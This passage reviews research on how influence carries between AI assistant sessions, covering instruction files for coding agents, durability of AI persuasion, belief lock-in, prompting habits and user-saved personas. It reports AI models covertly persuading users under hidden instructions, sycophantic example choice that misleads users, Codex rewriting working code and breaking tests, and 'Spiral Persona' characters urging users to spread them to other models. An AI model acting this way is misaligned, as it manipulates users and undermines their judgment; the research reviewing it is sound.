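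A smaller study of newer models also found no clear benefit. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, gave Claude Code and Codex real tasks from three projects, with three attempts at each task. Claude Code passed 53.3 percent of its attempts without the project's AGENTS.md file and 55.6 percent with it, while Codex passed 58.8 percent without it and 56.9 percent with it. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the study could easily have missed a ten-point effect. Its analysis of failures is more informative, because it found that in the attempts that nearly passed, the agents had made engineering mistakes that no fact in the file would have prevented.

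### Why one study found savings

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, seem to contradict the finding on cost. They ran Codex on 124 small changes from 10 projects, with and without each project's existing AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and the median number of tokens the model wrote fell by 17 percent.

Khatri suggests that the studies disagree because a task that is borderline for one agent may be trivial or hopeless for another. That could affect success rates, but he describes Gloaguen and colleagues' study as covering only Claude-family agents, when it also tested Codex and Qwen. In that study, Codex with GPT-5.2, a close relative of the model Lulla and colleagues used, cost more to run with a file.

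A better explanation is that the researchers measured different things and chose different tasks. Lulla and colleagues measured time and output, while the cost figures also include everything the model reads. Their median total token count, which includes reading, rose by about 1 percent with the file. They chose only changes of at most 100 lines, in projects whose files covered conventions, architecture and the project's purpose. They reviewed 50 results to rule out empty or random edits but didn't test whether the code was correct, so an agent that skipped useful tests would still have looked efficient.

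The file's instructions probably matter too. In one of Khatri's projects, the file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code then ran the whole suite an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished sooner. This small, exploratory result suggests how a file can save time in one project while a file that requires extra testing adds time in another.

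Passing tests is also a narrow measure of benefit, since code can pass and still be hard to maintain. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed open-source projects whose first AI tool was a coding agent. After adoption, a standard measure of code complexity rose by 53 percent in projects with no committed AI configuration and by 27 percent in projects with some. The configuration files may have limited the increase, but teams that write them may also be more careful, and some teams added theirs only after adopting the agent. The researchers present the result as a hypothesis for others to test.

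### When the file is out of date

A line in an instruction file such as "Use print() for progress messages" is written as a rule but may only record how the code worked when a person or model wrote it. Xu and Wu tested what happens when the code changes and the line doesn't. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file called for one convention and all the existing code used another. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol then each added a feature to every project. Each convention was outdated in some projects and current in others, so a model's own preferences couldn't explain the result.

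The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1 percent of their choices and the existing code in 4.2 percent. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs and still mostly followed the file. In one reply it listed the modules that used the newer convention and said they "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault. The main exceptions were choices about storing money and configuration settings, where it followed the file less than half the time.

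Codex rarely mentioned the conflict. In 20 of its 80 runs it rewrote working code to match the file, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed.

The remedy was also a standing instruction, so it relied on the same authority that caused the problem. One sentence in the user's own instruction file, which applies to all their projects, instructed the agent to follow the existing code wherever documentation and code disagree, and to report each inconsistency. With it, 91.4 percent of choices followed the code, Codex stopped rewriting working modules, and the share of runs that passed the tests rose from 89.4 to 100 percent.

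This fits Xu and Wu's explanation that agents follow the file because it arrives as an instruction, but it doesn't isolate that cause, because they never delivered the same file as tool output for comparison. The file was also always the incorrect source. If a team had just adopted a new convention and recorded it in the file before changing the code, the same sentence would be an instruction to keep using the old one.

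A mistake in such a file can also reinforce itself. Each session that follows an outdated line adds code that agrees with it, so a later session finds some support for it in the project. Large projects do have outdated instruction files. Xu and Wu found that after the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web pages, an instruction file for agents still listed version 18 for 13 days.

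### How closely people review the drafts

A defender of the first view would expect the person to act as a filter, and their main opportunity to do so is when they approve the draft. They can return to it later, but many developers don't. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that developers in 441 company code repositories had committed 73.8 percent of AI configuration files once and never changed them. Dos Santos and colleagues looked at the main instruction files of 100 popular open-source projects and found that a smaller share, 24, had a single commit. Work on all 24 projects had continued, and two had more than 1,500 later commits each.

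Dos Santos and colleagues use "Init Fossilization" for the problem of a generated file becoming permanent because nobody reviews or updates it. Having only one commit is a rough sign that this has happened to a file, since the history doesn't show whether a model wrote it, how carefully someone read it before committing it, or whether it has become wrong. A file may also go unchanged because it is still right. But Xu and Wu cite a check of 356 public repositories that flagged 23 percent for having instruction files that referred to code that no longer existed.

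Dos Santos and colleagues looked at 383 pull requests that changed these instruction files. A pull request is a proposed change to a project that others can comment on before accepting it. Only 17 of the 383 contained a relevant discussion of the file between people, and only two of those discussed a problem with it. Reviewers may have read the files without commenting, but the low counts suggest that people seldom argue over the wording of text that will steer every later session.

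Approving a draft is also harder than it looks. The treasurer can easily tell whether "prefers short answers" is true, but can't easily predict how that line will affect the assistant's answer to a question about a medical test a year later. Omissions are even harder to spot, because the draft contains no sign of them.

### Applying this to personal assistants

These studies show that standing instructions can change what an agent does without improving its work, and that current agents may follow them despite contrary evidence. The effects could be larger or smaller for personal assistants. For example, an assistant has no project folder where it can look up the user, so the instructions it drafts may be the only description of the user that later sessions receive. This resembles the experiment without documentation, where model-written files did help, but it also leaves the assistant with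 less to check the description against.

But an assistant may give contrary evidence more weight in a chat. If the treasurer's custom instructions mention a database and the treasurer types "we went back to the spreadsheet", the correction comes from the user, not from a tool. If Xu and Wu's explanation is right, the model should give that correction more weight than it gives conflicting code. It might not give the same weight to a web page it finds itself. The agents in these experiments worked unattended, so nobody was there to correct them.

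Success is also harder to define for personal help. Suppose a user asks for custom instructions after a discouraging week, and the assistant writes "prefers encouragement to criticism". The line may be accurate and the user may like the results, but it could make the assistant too gentle with a bad business plan months later. A test suite wouldn't detect that effect, and measuring it would take a randomized comparison of different drafts, which none of these studies included.

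People may review a description of themselves more closely than a project file. In a comment that Willison quotes, Mikhail Parakhin recalled that the Bing team first planned to let users see and edit the profiles its memory feature had built. The team hid the profiles after users objected to entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies". Such careful readers could catch many mistakes in a draft, but they might also delete accurate lines they dislike and keep flattering ones that are wrong.

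## How long beliefs taken from an assistant last

A belief can fade without anyone deciding to drop it, unlike a standing instruction, which stays in force until someone changes it. A belief carries over only if the person still holds it when the next session starts and it changes what they type. If the treasurer forgets within a week that the assistant recommended a database, and hasn't saved the answer or acted on it, the advice never reaches another session.

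Researchers know much more about how long such beliefs last than about how they affect later prompts. Most of the evidence comes from persuasion experiments, in which an AI argues for a position and people rate their agreement before the conversation, right after it, and sometimes again weeks later.

### What remains after weeks and months

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had UK adults discuss political issues with models instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A month later, 36 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained in one set of conversations and 42 percent in another. Talking to GPT-4o had also changed people's views 41 percent more than reading a 200-word message it had written.

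*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers, and surveyed 2,782 participants again after five to ten months, with a median of ten. On a 100-point scale, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers hadn't preregistered the follow-up, but participants returned at similar rates whether they had talked to an AI or a human.

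The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. When limited to messages as short and slow as a debater's, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Without that limit, an AI that tries to persuade people can influence them more than a human adviser can, at least at first.

Corrections of factual errors may last longer. Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, recruited 375 people who believed at least one myth about psychology, such as that we use only 10 percent of our brains. One group discussed their strongest myth with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another read a textbook-style passage about it, and a third chatted with the AI about something else. In the group that discussed the myth, average belief in it fell from 91 out of 100 to 52. It was 50 after ten days and 57 after two months.

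Belief also fell among those who had chatted about something else, from 85 just after the conversation to 75 two months later, so the gap between the two groups is a better measure of the AI's effect. That gap shrank from 33 points to 18, meaning about 55 percent of the effect remained. At two months, the AI's lead over the textbook passage was too small to be statistically reliable.

The lasting effect was also narrow, since discussing one myth made no clear difference to belief in the others. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) had 67 people discuss with an AI whether news items were real, in sessions spread over a month. Accuracy rose by 21 percent with the AI's help, but by week 4 people's unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3 percent lower than at the start. People can keep a conclusion without learning to reach the next one themselves,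 which gives them a reason to ask the assistant again.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found that changes in people's moral judgments had not faded after two weeks. Fifty-three people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of them with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their ratings. The ratings it tried to lower averaged 7.5 before the conversation, 7.0 just after it and 6.8 at the follow-up 14 to 16 days later. Those it tried to raise went from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. The further change after the conversation could be due to chance.

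This is weak evidence. The participants averaged 23 years old and were recruited through one university's mailing lists and online advertisements. Only 47 of them returned, and only 26 had given ratings low enough for the chatbot to push up. Effects on how severely people wanted to punish the acts were inconsistent. The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle anyway when people rate the same thing twice. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. The comparison scenarios alone can't rule it out, because their average rating was already near the middle.

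Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran a short test of durability before their main experiment. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either favored it or gave both sides. The favorable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's views vary, so researchers can use it to compare shifts on different scales.)

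| Source | Subject | Time since the conversation | Share of the immediate effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgments | About 2 weeks | All of it |
| Velez and colleagues | Social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | UK politics | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Corbett and Tangen | Psychology myths | 2 months | About 55% |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | UK politics | 10 months (median) | 14% |

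The studies differ in subject, model and method, so the rows don't form a single curve. But the two results on UK politics suggest that changes in opinion fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If an effect lost 60 percent of its size every month, only about 0.01 percent would remain after ten months, rather than the 14 percent reported. Regular users return to an assistant within days, when much of the effect should remain.

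A belief can also affect later sessions after it has faded, if the person acted on it before then. If the treasurer sets up the database that same evening, they may ask the assistant to repair it a year later, even if they no longer have an opinion about databases. Follow-up surveys miss this because they measure current opinions. In a fundraising test by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, talking to an AI raised the average amount people donated out of a £1 bonus by 21 pence. About four and a half months later, the conversation had no detectable effect on what people gave from another bonus, but the charity still had the first donation.

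### When the subject rarely comes up

In most of these experiments, people discussed a subject because researchers asked them to. Velez and colleagues let people choose their own subjects in their main experiment. They built a chatbot service similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks. They also asked people who already had an assistant to bring a description of themselves that it had written, much as people do when they switch to Claude or Gemini.

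For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version of the assistant with hidden instructions about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. This version argued against each person's existing view whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The others kept using the ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

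Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes-or-no vote. By that measure, the overt conversation shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the covert persuasion shifted it by about 1 point, which could be chance.

Velez and colleagues' main explanation is that basic income rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people with the covert version never saw a mention. After five weeks only a third had seen one, so the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's home page. Without these additions, the share who never saw a mention would have been higher.

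The rarity of covert arguments can't fully explain the small effect. Among people who received an argument because of the hidden instructions, the estimated shift was only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings got more than twice as many covert arguments as those whose chats offered the fewest, but their views moved no further. Velez and colleagues suggest that passing mentions are only weakly persuasive. Sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one.

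Fading may also have contributed. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the previous seven days. These people may differ from the rest in other ways, since they chose what to talk about.

The experiment supports the idea that the person acts as a filter, at least for remarks the assistant makes in passing. It is weaker evidence about advice people ask for. The treasurer asked which tool to use, so the assistant could argue for the database at length, as the chatbot did in the overt conversation.

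An opinion also carries over only if the person asks about its subject again after the assistant has influenced them. On Velez and colleagues' service, 0.3 percent of conversations concerned immigration. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would return to immigration about every 33 weeks, and most of a shift in opinion would probably have faded by then. Everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5 percent of conversations, so the same person would ask one about every two weeks.

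But people ask about some subjects more often than others. The treasurer may ask about the database every day for a month. Beliefs about a current project therefore have many more chances to carry over into later sessions than the opinions about public policy that most persuasion researchers study.

### When an echo looks like new evidence

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues call for tests of whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects of a single conversation. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models mathematically how those effects could compound. In the model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate the same unknown number. In every round, each person makes a noisy measurement and tells the AI their current estimate and how sure they are. The AI combines these reports and announces the result, and each person combines the announcement with their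 own measurements.

People in the model treat the announcement as independent evidence, even though it includes what they reported earlier. So they count the same measurements twice and report back with too much confidence, which the AI then passes on to everyone.

Let λ1 be the weight the AI gives to each person's report and λ2 the weight each person gives to the AI's announcement. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. One trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by

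(N − 1)λ1λ2

because N − 1 people each contribute to the announcement with weight λ1 and then take it back with weight λ2. The threshold is where this product equals 1. With 100 people, so that N = 101, a small difference in trust decides which side of it the group is on:

- If both weights are 0.09, the product is 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81. Each echo is weaker than the last, and the total weight of a measurement, 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 and so on, settles at about 5.3. People become overconfident, but every measurement eventually gets the same extra weight, so the errors average out and the estimates approach the truth.
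- If both weights are 0.11, the product is 1.21. The echo grows on every trip, and after ten trips it has 6.7 times its original weight. The earliest measurements have echoed most often, so new ones can't outweigh them, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer.

Qiu and colleagues prove that the probability of settling on the true value is zero above the threshold. They also ran 15 simulations at each of several values. At 0.9 the estimates approached the truth, and at 1.1 every run settled on a false value.

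In the equations, a single user makes N − 1 equal to 1, so the threshold is λ1λ2 = 1, which is much harder to pass. If the user gives the assistant's answers half weight, the assistant has to give the user's opinion more than double weight to pass it. A very agreeable assistant might do that. It would need no memory, because the user brings the inflated belief back each time. The user could break the loop by remembering that the assistant was only agreeing with them, but Zindulka and colleagues found that people often forget which ideas came from a chatbot.

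Qiu and colleagues describe a different feedback loop, in which users' beliefs return to them through a retrained model. Their λ1 represents how strongly developers train the model on people's preferences. Their data from real conversations therefore provide only indirect evidence about beliefs that users themselves carry between sessions.

### What users wrote after each model update

To test the hypothesis, Qiu and colleagues used an earlier release of WildChat, with 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users. A language model extracted concepts from the conversations, and software arranged these concepts in a tree by meaning. Users' messages counted as diverse if the concepts in them were far apart in the tree. The main analysis covered the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

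The researchers expected diversity to fall over time, and to start falling faster whenever the site switched to a newer version of GPT. The results were mixed:

- Over time, diversity on the main measure fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5.
- The trend on the main measure turned downward at all three version switches. Other measures mostly agreed, but the results for the last GPT-3.5 switch were ambiguous.
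- Among the most active 1 percent of users, all six analyses pointed to lower diversity after updates. Only two of the six results were statistically significant, and the main measure was not one of them.

Unlike the persuasion experiments, this test examined what people wrote to an assistant. But it didn't follow any belief from one session to another, and people may use a new version for different tasks. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred and recommend randomized experiments.

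### From a changed belief to a changed question

A belief taken from an assistant can last without affecting what the user asks later. If the treasurer still prefers databases a week later but asks only for a reminder about membership fees, the prompt won't mention that preference. The persuasion experiments measure opinions rather than later prompts, so they can't detect this. No published study seems to have tracked a belief from an assistant's answer to the first prompt of a new session.

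There is good evidence that people's beliefs affect the questions they ask. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) found across 21 studies with 9,906 participants that people's existing beliefs influence their search terms. Someone who thinks caffeine is harmful may search for its health risks instead of its health effects, and the results then support what they already thought. Leung and Urminsky found the same problem with ChatGPT, and prompting people to correct for it had little effect. But they studied beliefs people already held, not ones an assistant had just given them.

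The questions people ask can also change when their opinions don't. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, asked 115 people to research a disputed issue, such as student debt, with either a search engine or a chatbot. For each person, they subtracted the percentage of queries that went against the person's existing view from the percentage that favored it. The difference averaged 1.5 points with the search engine and 15 to 16 points with two versions of the chatbot. People's stated attitudes barely moved in any group, so an opinion survey would not have detected the change.

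The chat format may explain that result, since people tend to express themselves more fully in conversation. In a second experiment, with 213 people, Sharma, Liao and Xiao varied the slant of the chatbot's answers instead. Participants' queries were more one-sided when the chatbot reinforced their views. This suggests that an answer can influence the next question, at least within a session.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports an experiment in which 557 people tried to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4 and 6, which was that all three were even. In each of three rounds, people told a chatbot their guess and how sure they were, and between rounds the chatbot gave them another example. When the examples were random sets of even numbers, 29.5 percent of people found the rule. When GPT-5.1 chose examples in its usual way, only 5.9 percent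 did, but people in that group still became more confident.

The researchers explain this with a model of a perfectly rational person. Suppose people state each possible rule, h, as often as they believe it, and the chatbot always picks an example to fit the stated rule. The examples then appear exactly as often as people already expected. Averaged over many people,

average of p(h | new example) = p(h)

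so the group gets no closer to the truth. But each individual keeps seeing examples that fit their own guess and becomes surer of it. The experiment took about five minutes, so it can't show whether people would bring a wrong guess to a later session.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) covers a longer period of 28 days. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. The researchers asked whether they would choose an AI or a human to talk to about personal issues. According to the paper's full title, AI support "shifts preferences even when it is not" chosen. Preferring to take personal problems to an AI is close to deciding what the next session will cover, but the evidence for that preference here is a survey answer.

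Velez and colleagues may already have the data for a better test. People randomly assigned to the covert version had 92,308 conversations. If they later raised basic income themselves more often than the others, or asked about it more favorably, their earlier sessions would probably be the cause. The test could use only the first message of each conversation, because the hidden instructions were still active in later sessions and could affect anything a user wrote after the assistant's first reply. The researchers would also have to confirm that the service carried nothing over from earlier chats.

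## Whether an assistant shapes how its users ask

A user's way of asking can affect every session, while an opinion matters only when its subject comes up. Suppose the treasurer begins each request with "please help me" and asks for a short list, whether the subject is membership fees or a broken printer. This habit carries something from earlier sessions into new ones if the assistant's answers taught it, but not if the treasurer has always written this way to everyone, however often the wording recurs.

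Chat logs show clearly that people have lasting habits in how they ask, but the logs are much less useful for finding out where those habits came from.

### How soon phrasing settles

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) studies 139,535 WildChat sessions by 7,955 users from April 2023 to May 2024. It looks only at the first message of each session and separates the task from the phrasing around it. In "Please write a poem about rain", the task is "write a poem about rain" and the phrasing is "Please [task]". It sets aside pasted material and any role the user gave the model.

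Software converted each phrasing into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so the researchers could measure how much two phrasings differed. They counted a phrasing as a new kind if it wasn't close to anything the same user had tried before, and did the same for tasks. For the 2,032 users with the longest records, these curves fit the average totals after i sessions:

kinds of task ≈ 0.645 i + 0.90

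kinds of phrasing ≈ 1.004 ln(i + 0.768) + 0.45

After 20 sessions, the average user had tried about 14 kinds of task but only 3.5 kinds of phrasing, and 2.2 of those had appeared by the fifth session.

When the researchers shuffled the order of each user's sessions, the trend toward steadier phrasing almost disappeared. Users' phrasing therefore did change over their first sessions, which a fixed personal style can't explain by itself. But it could have become steadier because the novelty wore off, without any influence from the assistant's answers.

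Users' phrasings also didn't become more alike. On a scale where 0 means identical, the phrasings of two different users stayed about 0.156 apart, while one user's successive phrasings were 0.08 to 0.11 apart. If the assistant taught everyone to ask the same way, the gap between users should have narrowed. The assistant could still have a weaker influence. Zhu and colleagues point out that a chatbot gives a passable answer to almost any wording, so people have little reason to change their first wording.

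### Early wording that keeps returning

The researchers also tracked 13 words and phrases, such as "please", "help" and "can you". People who used one of them in their first five sessions went on to use it 5.7 to 49.4 times as often as people who hadn't. For "please", the rates were 29 percent and 2.5 percent. For comparison, the ratios for the letter "b" and the comma were only 2.2 and 2.4.

These figures compare different people, so the ratios could be large even if nobody learned anything. Imagine that 10 percent of users put "please" in half of their opening messages, the other 90 percent put it in 2 percent of theirs, and no one ever changes:

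- In their first five sessions, 97 percent of the polite users and about 10 percent of the others say "please" at least once.
- Polite users therefore make up 53 percent of those who said it early, and this group uses the word in 27 percent of later sessions.
- Polite users make up only 0.4 percent of everyone else, and that group uses it in 2.2 percent of later sessions.

The ratio comes to about 12.5, close to the 11.5 that Zhu and colleagues found for "please".

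The researchers anticipated this problem and ran a regression that allowed each user a different underlying tendency to use the word. Early use still had a large effect. But this type of regression assumes that the underlying tendency is unrelated to early use, and that isn't true of habitually polite people. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't support causal claims.

### The switch to GPT-4

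WildChat's site added GPT-4 in October 2023, and 246 users had enough sessions with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for a comparison. Their last few phrasings with GPT-3.5 were very similar to each other. Their first few with GPT-4 differed from those earlier phrasings about as much as a new user's early attempts differ from each other. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a return to exploration.

The result shows that settled habits can change, but not that the new model's answers changed them. Users knew they were switching models and chose when to do it, and they may have used the stronger model for different tasks. The measure compares old phrasings with new ones, so it can't distinguish exploration from a single change to another fixed phrasing.

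### Habits on a mainstream assistant

Hicke and Tomlinson, who counted WildChat's templates, also followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. They left out anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so that most of the rest would be new to it. They compared the first and last quarters of each person's active days.

The researchers measured complexity by sentence length, which rose 6 to 10 percent for individual users. Over the same period, the change across all Copilot users was about three times as large, mostly because people who joined later already wrote differently from those who had joined earlier. The overall trend alone would therefore greatly overstate how much individuals learned.

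The differences between light and heavy users were even larger, about ten times the change within individuals, and they appeared early, which seems to favor the idea that people arrive with their habits. But the first quarter of a heavy user's active days covers at least six days. If early answers shape a habit within about five sessions, as the WildChat results allow, much of the learning would be over before that quarter ended. Averages can also hide learning in opposite directions, as Hicke and Tomlinson note. If one person learns to write longer requests and another learns to write shorter ones, the average may not change.

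New Copilot users weren't necessarily new to chatbots either, because ChatGPT had been available since late 2022. In *Trapped by Expectations*, Liu, Karimnazarov and White (2025) studied what people bring from other products by having 450 people work through a decision with ChatGPT. Experienced users of search engines wrote structured queries and barely changed them, while frequent users of voice assistants tended to give commands. Frequent ChatGPT users hedged less and changed their approach more often. A habit that someone brings to one assistant may therefore come from using another, although the researchers didn't randomly assign past experience.

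Hicke and Tomlinson also warn that WildChat overrepresents "power" users, probably because its site was on Hugging Face, a platform popular with AI developers. Among the least active users, creative writing made up 21.6 percent of conversations on WildChat and 3.5 percent on Copilot. For programming, the shares were 14.5 and 5.1 percent. People who sought out such a site may have experimented more than most or arrived with firmer habits.

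### Newer logs

Both of these studies use data from 2023 and 2024, and models have since become much better at interpreting vague requests. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations. The later prompts were less polite and more fragmentary. The largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from stating the requested action to leaving the model to infer it. Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users have learned how much the system can work out. That is plausible, but the two samples may come from different people, so newcomers could have caused the change, as they did at Copilot.

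*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) covers a week of Claude conversations in February 2026. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely to refine their work with Claude over several exchanges and less likely to hand over a whole task. Their conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude. The gap was about 3 points when the researchers compared people doing the same kind of task, and 4 after they also accounted for model, country and type of use.

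This fits the idea that people learn from an assistant's answers which requests work. But Anthropic also names self-selection and survivorship as possible explanations. Early adopters may always have been better at this, and people who got poor results may have left before the researchers took their sample. Following the same people from their first session would remove the second problem and reduce the first.

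### Experiments that change what the assistant produces

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that comes close to measuring what carries over between sessions through users' habits of asking. In December 2023, 1,893 people each had at least ten attempts to reproduce a picture with an image generator. The researchers randomly gave them DALL-E 2, its stronger successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 that rewrote their prompts, without telling them which they had. The generator kept nothing from earlier attempts, so each attempt was like a separate session, and only the participant could carry anything from one to the next.

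People with DALL-E 3 produced closer matches than people with DALL-E 2. To find out why, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3. Let Q(m, p) be the average quality when model m receives the prompts p, and let p2 and p3 be the prompts that people wrote while using DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. The total improvement then splits into two parts:

Q(3, p3) − Q(2, p2) = [Q(3, p2) − Q(2, p2)] + [Q(3, p3) − Q(3, p2)]

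The first bracket, the gain from giving the old prompts to the better model, was 51 percent of the total. The other 49 percent came from changes in the prompts. Since people were randomly assigned to models, the images must have changed what they wrote next.

This is good evidence that a stateless system's outputs can affect later requests through the user. It doesn't show that a habit forms, because everything happened within 25 minutes and earlier prompts and images stayed on the screen. Participants also had a fixed target and could win an $8 bonus, which gave them more reason to experiment than most people have when they ask for a recipe.

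How users ask seems to depend less on an assistant's manner than on what it can do. *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned people a friendly or a direct chatbot to help them find an embassy on a map, and they copied only a few features of its style. *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that when an assistant asked clarifying questions before answering, people made fewer requests about their preferences afterward. Both results concern a single session.

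Users and chatbots also adapt to each other's wording, but chatbots adapt more. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured how much more likely each side of a WildChat conversation was to use a common noun just after the other side did. The increase was 14 percentage points for users and 44 for the model, compared with 10 to 13 in conversations between two people. Part of this must come from sharing a topic, but the model also followed users' function words, such as pronouns and prepositions, about twice as closely as users followed its own. An assistant that copies each user's style gives users little reason to change it, which may help explain why they don't grow more alike.

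A company could test where users' habits come from by randomly giving new users one of two versions of an assistant for their first five sessions. One version might handle brief requests well, while the other might ask for details first. Everyone would then move to the same version, with product memory turned off. If the two groups still opened their sessions differently months later, the early answers would be the cause. The two log studies don't allow this comparison, because neither assigned early answers at random.

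### Telling an assistant more over time

People can change how much they reveal as well as how they phrase requests. *Tailored to you* reports a Google DeepMind study in which 992 people talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that kept nothing between sessions, one that received summaries of earlier conversations, or one that received a summary of a survey the person had filled in beforehand.

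Closeness to the chatbot rose at similar rates in all three groups. With the chatbot that kept nothing, it rose by 0.15 points per session, or about 0.6 points between the first day and the fifth. People also reported that their conversations were becoming deeper and more intimate, again at similar rates in every group. By the end, their agreement that it is acceptable to share intimate information with AI had risen by an average of 0.74 points.

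The researchers also counted the personal details in people's messages. The count rose by about 0.16 per session without personalization and by about 0.25 with memory of earlier conversations. Product memory may therefore speed up disclosure, but people also disclosed more over time without it. This analysis was exploratory, and the difference between the two groups' overall averages, 3.04 and 3.34, fell just short of statistical significance.

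In the group without personalization, the chatbot started fresh each day, so any lasting effect of the earlier conversations must have come through the person. But the conversations may not have caused the whole increase. The study's list of daily topics begins with the qualities of an ideal relationship and ends with a past hurt and a difficult conversation the person needs to have. If everyone followed that order, the later topics alone could have drawn out more personal details. The study also had no group that discussed the same topics with a human or wrote about them in a diary. Five days of practice at talking about relationships might make people more open with any listener.

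The random assignment shows that adding personalization made little difference to closeness. But no group received a chatbot designed to discourage disclosure, so the study can't establish how much the chatbot's earlier answers contributed.

### How little a habit can reveal about one answer

Even if an assistant did create a habit, the habit may contain almost no information about any particular answer. Suppose a person settles on one of k ways of asking. Call the habit h and the earlier answers y1 to yn, and assume the answers are independent of one another. Then

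I(y1; h) + … + I(yn; h) ≤ log₂ k

With k possible habits, a user's habit can hold at most log₂ k bits about all the earlier answers combined. For four possible habits and 20 earlier answers, the limit is 2 bits in total, or an average of 0.1 bits per answer. A pasted answer of 300 words could carry thousands of bits.

One answer can still affect the outcome. Suppose the treasurer tries brief requests in five sessions, each with an even chance of a good answer, and keeps asking briefly only if at least three of the answers are good. If the first answer is good, the treasurer needs two more from the remaining four, which happens 69 percent of the time. If it is poor, the chance of keeping the habit falls to 31 percent. That one answer therefore changes the chance by 38 percentage points, and the habit may last for years. Yet observing the habit later gives only about 0.1 bits of information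 about whether the first answer was good. Answers that come after the habit has settled have no effect on it.

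## Personas that users carry from one session to the next

A user can save a whole character as a persona prompt, which can include the character's name, manner, opinions and history with the user. This can preserve more detail than a habit of asking, which holds little information about any one answer. Someone who pastes the prompt into a new session may get replies from a familiar character within seconds.

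Personas look more like continuity between sessions than anything else users carry over. But when a character seems to return, the resemblance might come from the user or the model's weights instead of the pasted text, and most reports of returning characters don't separate these causes.

### Seeds and spores

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (September 2025), the researcher Adele Lopez describes a pattern she found in hundreds of online accounts, mostly on Reddit. In early April 2025, people who had been talking a lot to ChatGPT, usually to GPT-4o, began reporting that it had "awakened". A named character had appeared that claimed to be self-aware and kept writing about spirals and recursion. Lopez calls these characters Spiral Personas. Users posted the personas' writings and often let the model write their own comments. Some answered each other with text copied from their assistants. CivAI's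 *Parasitic AI*, an update Lopez wrote in March 2026, reports that one user joked that people had become "copy and paste bots".

To bring a character back, the user and the model wrote a description of it, which the user pasted into new sessions. Users also took characters to other companies' models, including Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, often at the assistant's suggestion.

Lopez calls a text a "seed" if it evokes a general type of character, and a "spore" if it restores a particular one. Using a seed is like asking an actor to play a detective, while using a spore is like giving the actor notes on Sherlock Holmes. Seeds were usually a paragraph or two long. People shared them with strangers, but most kept their spores for personal use.

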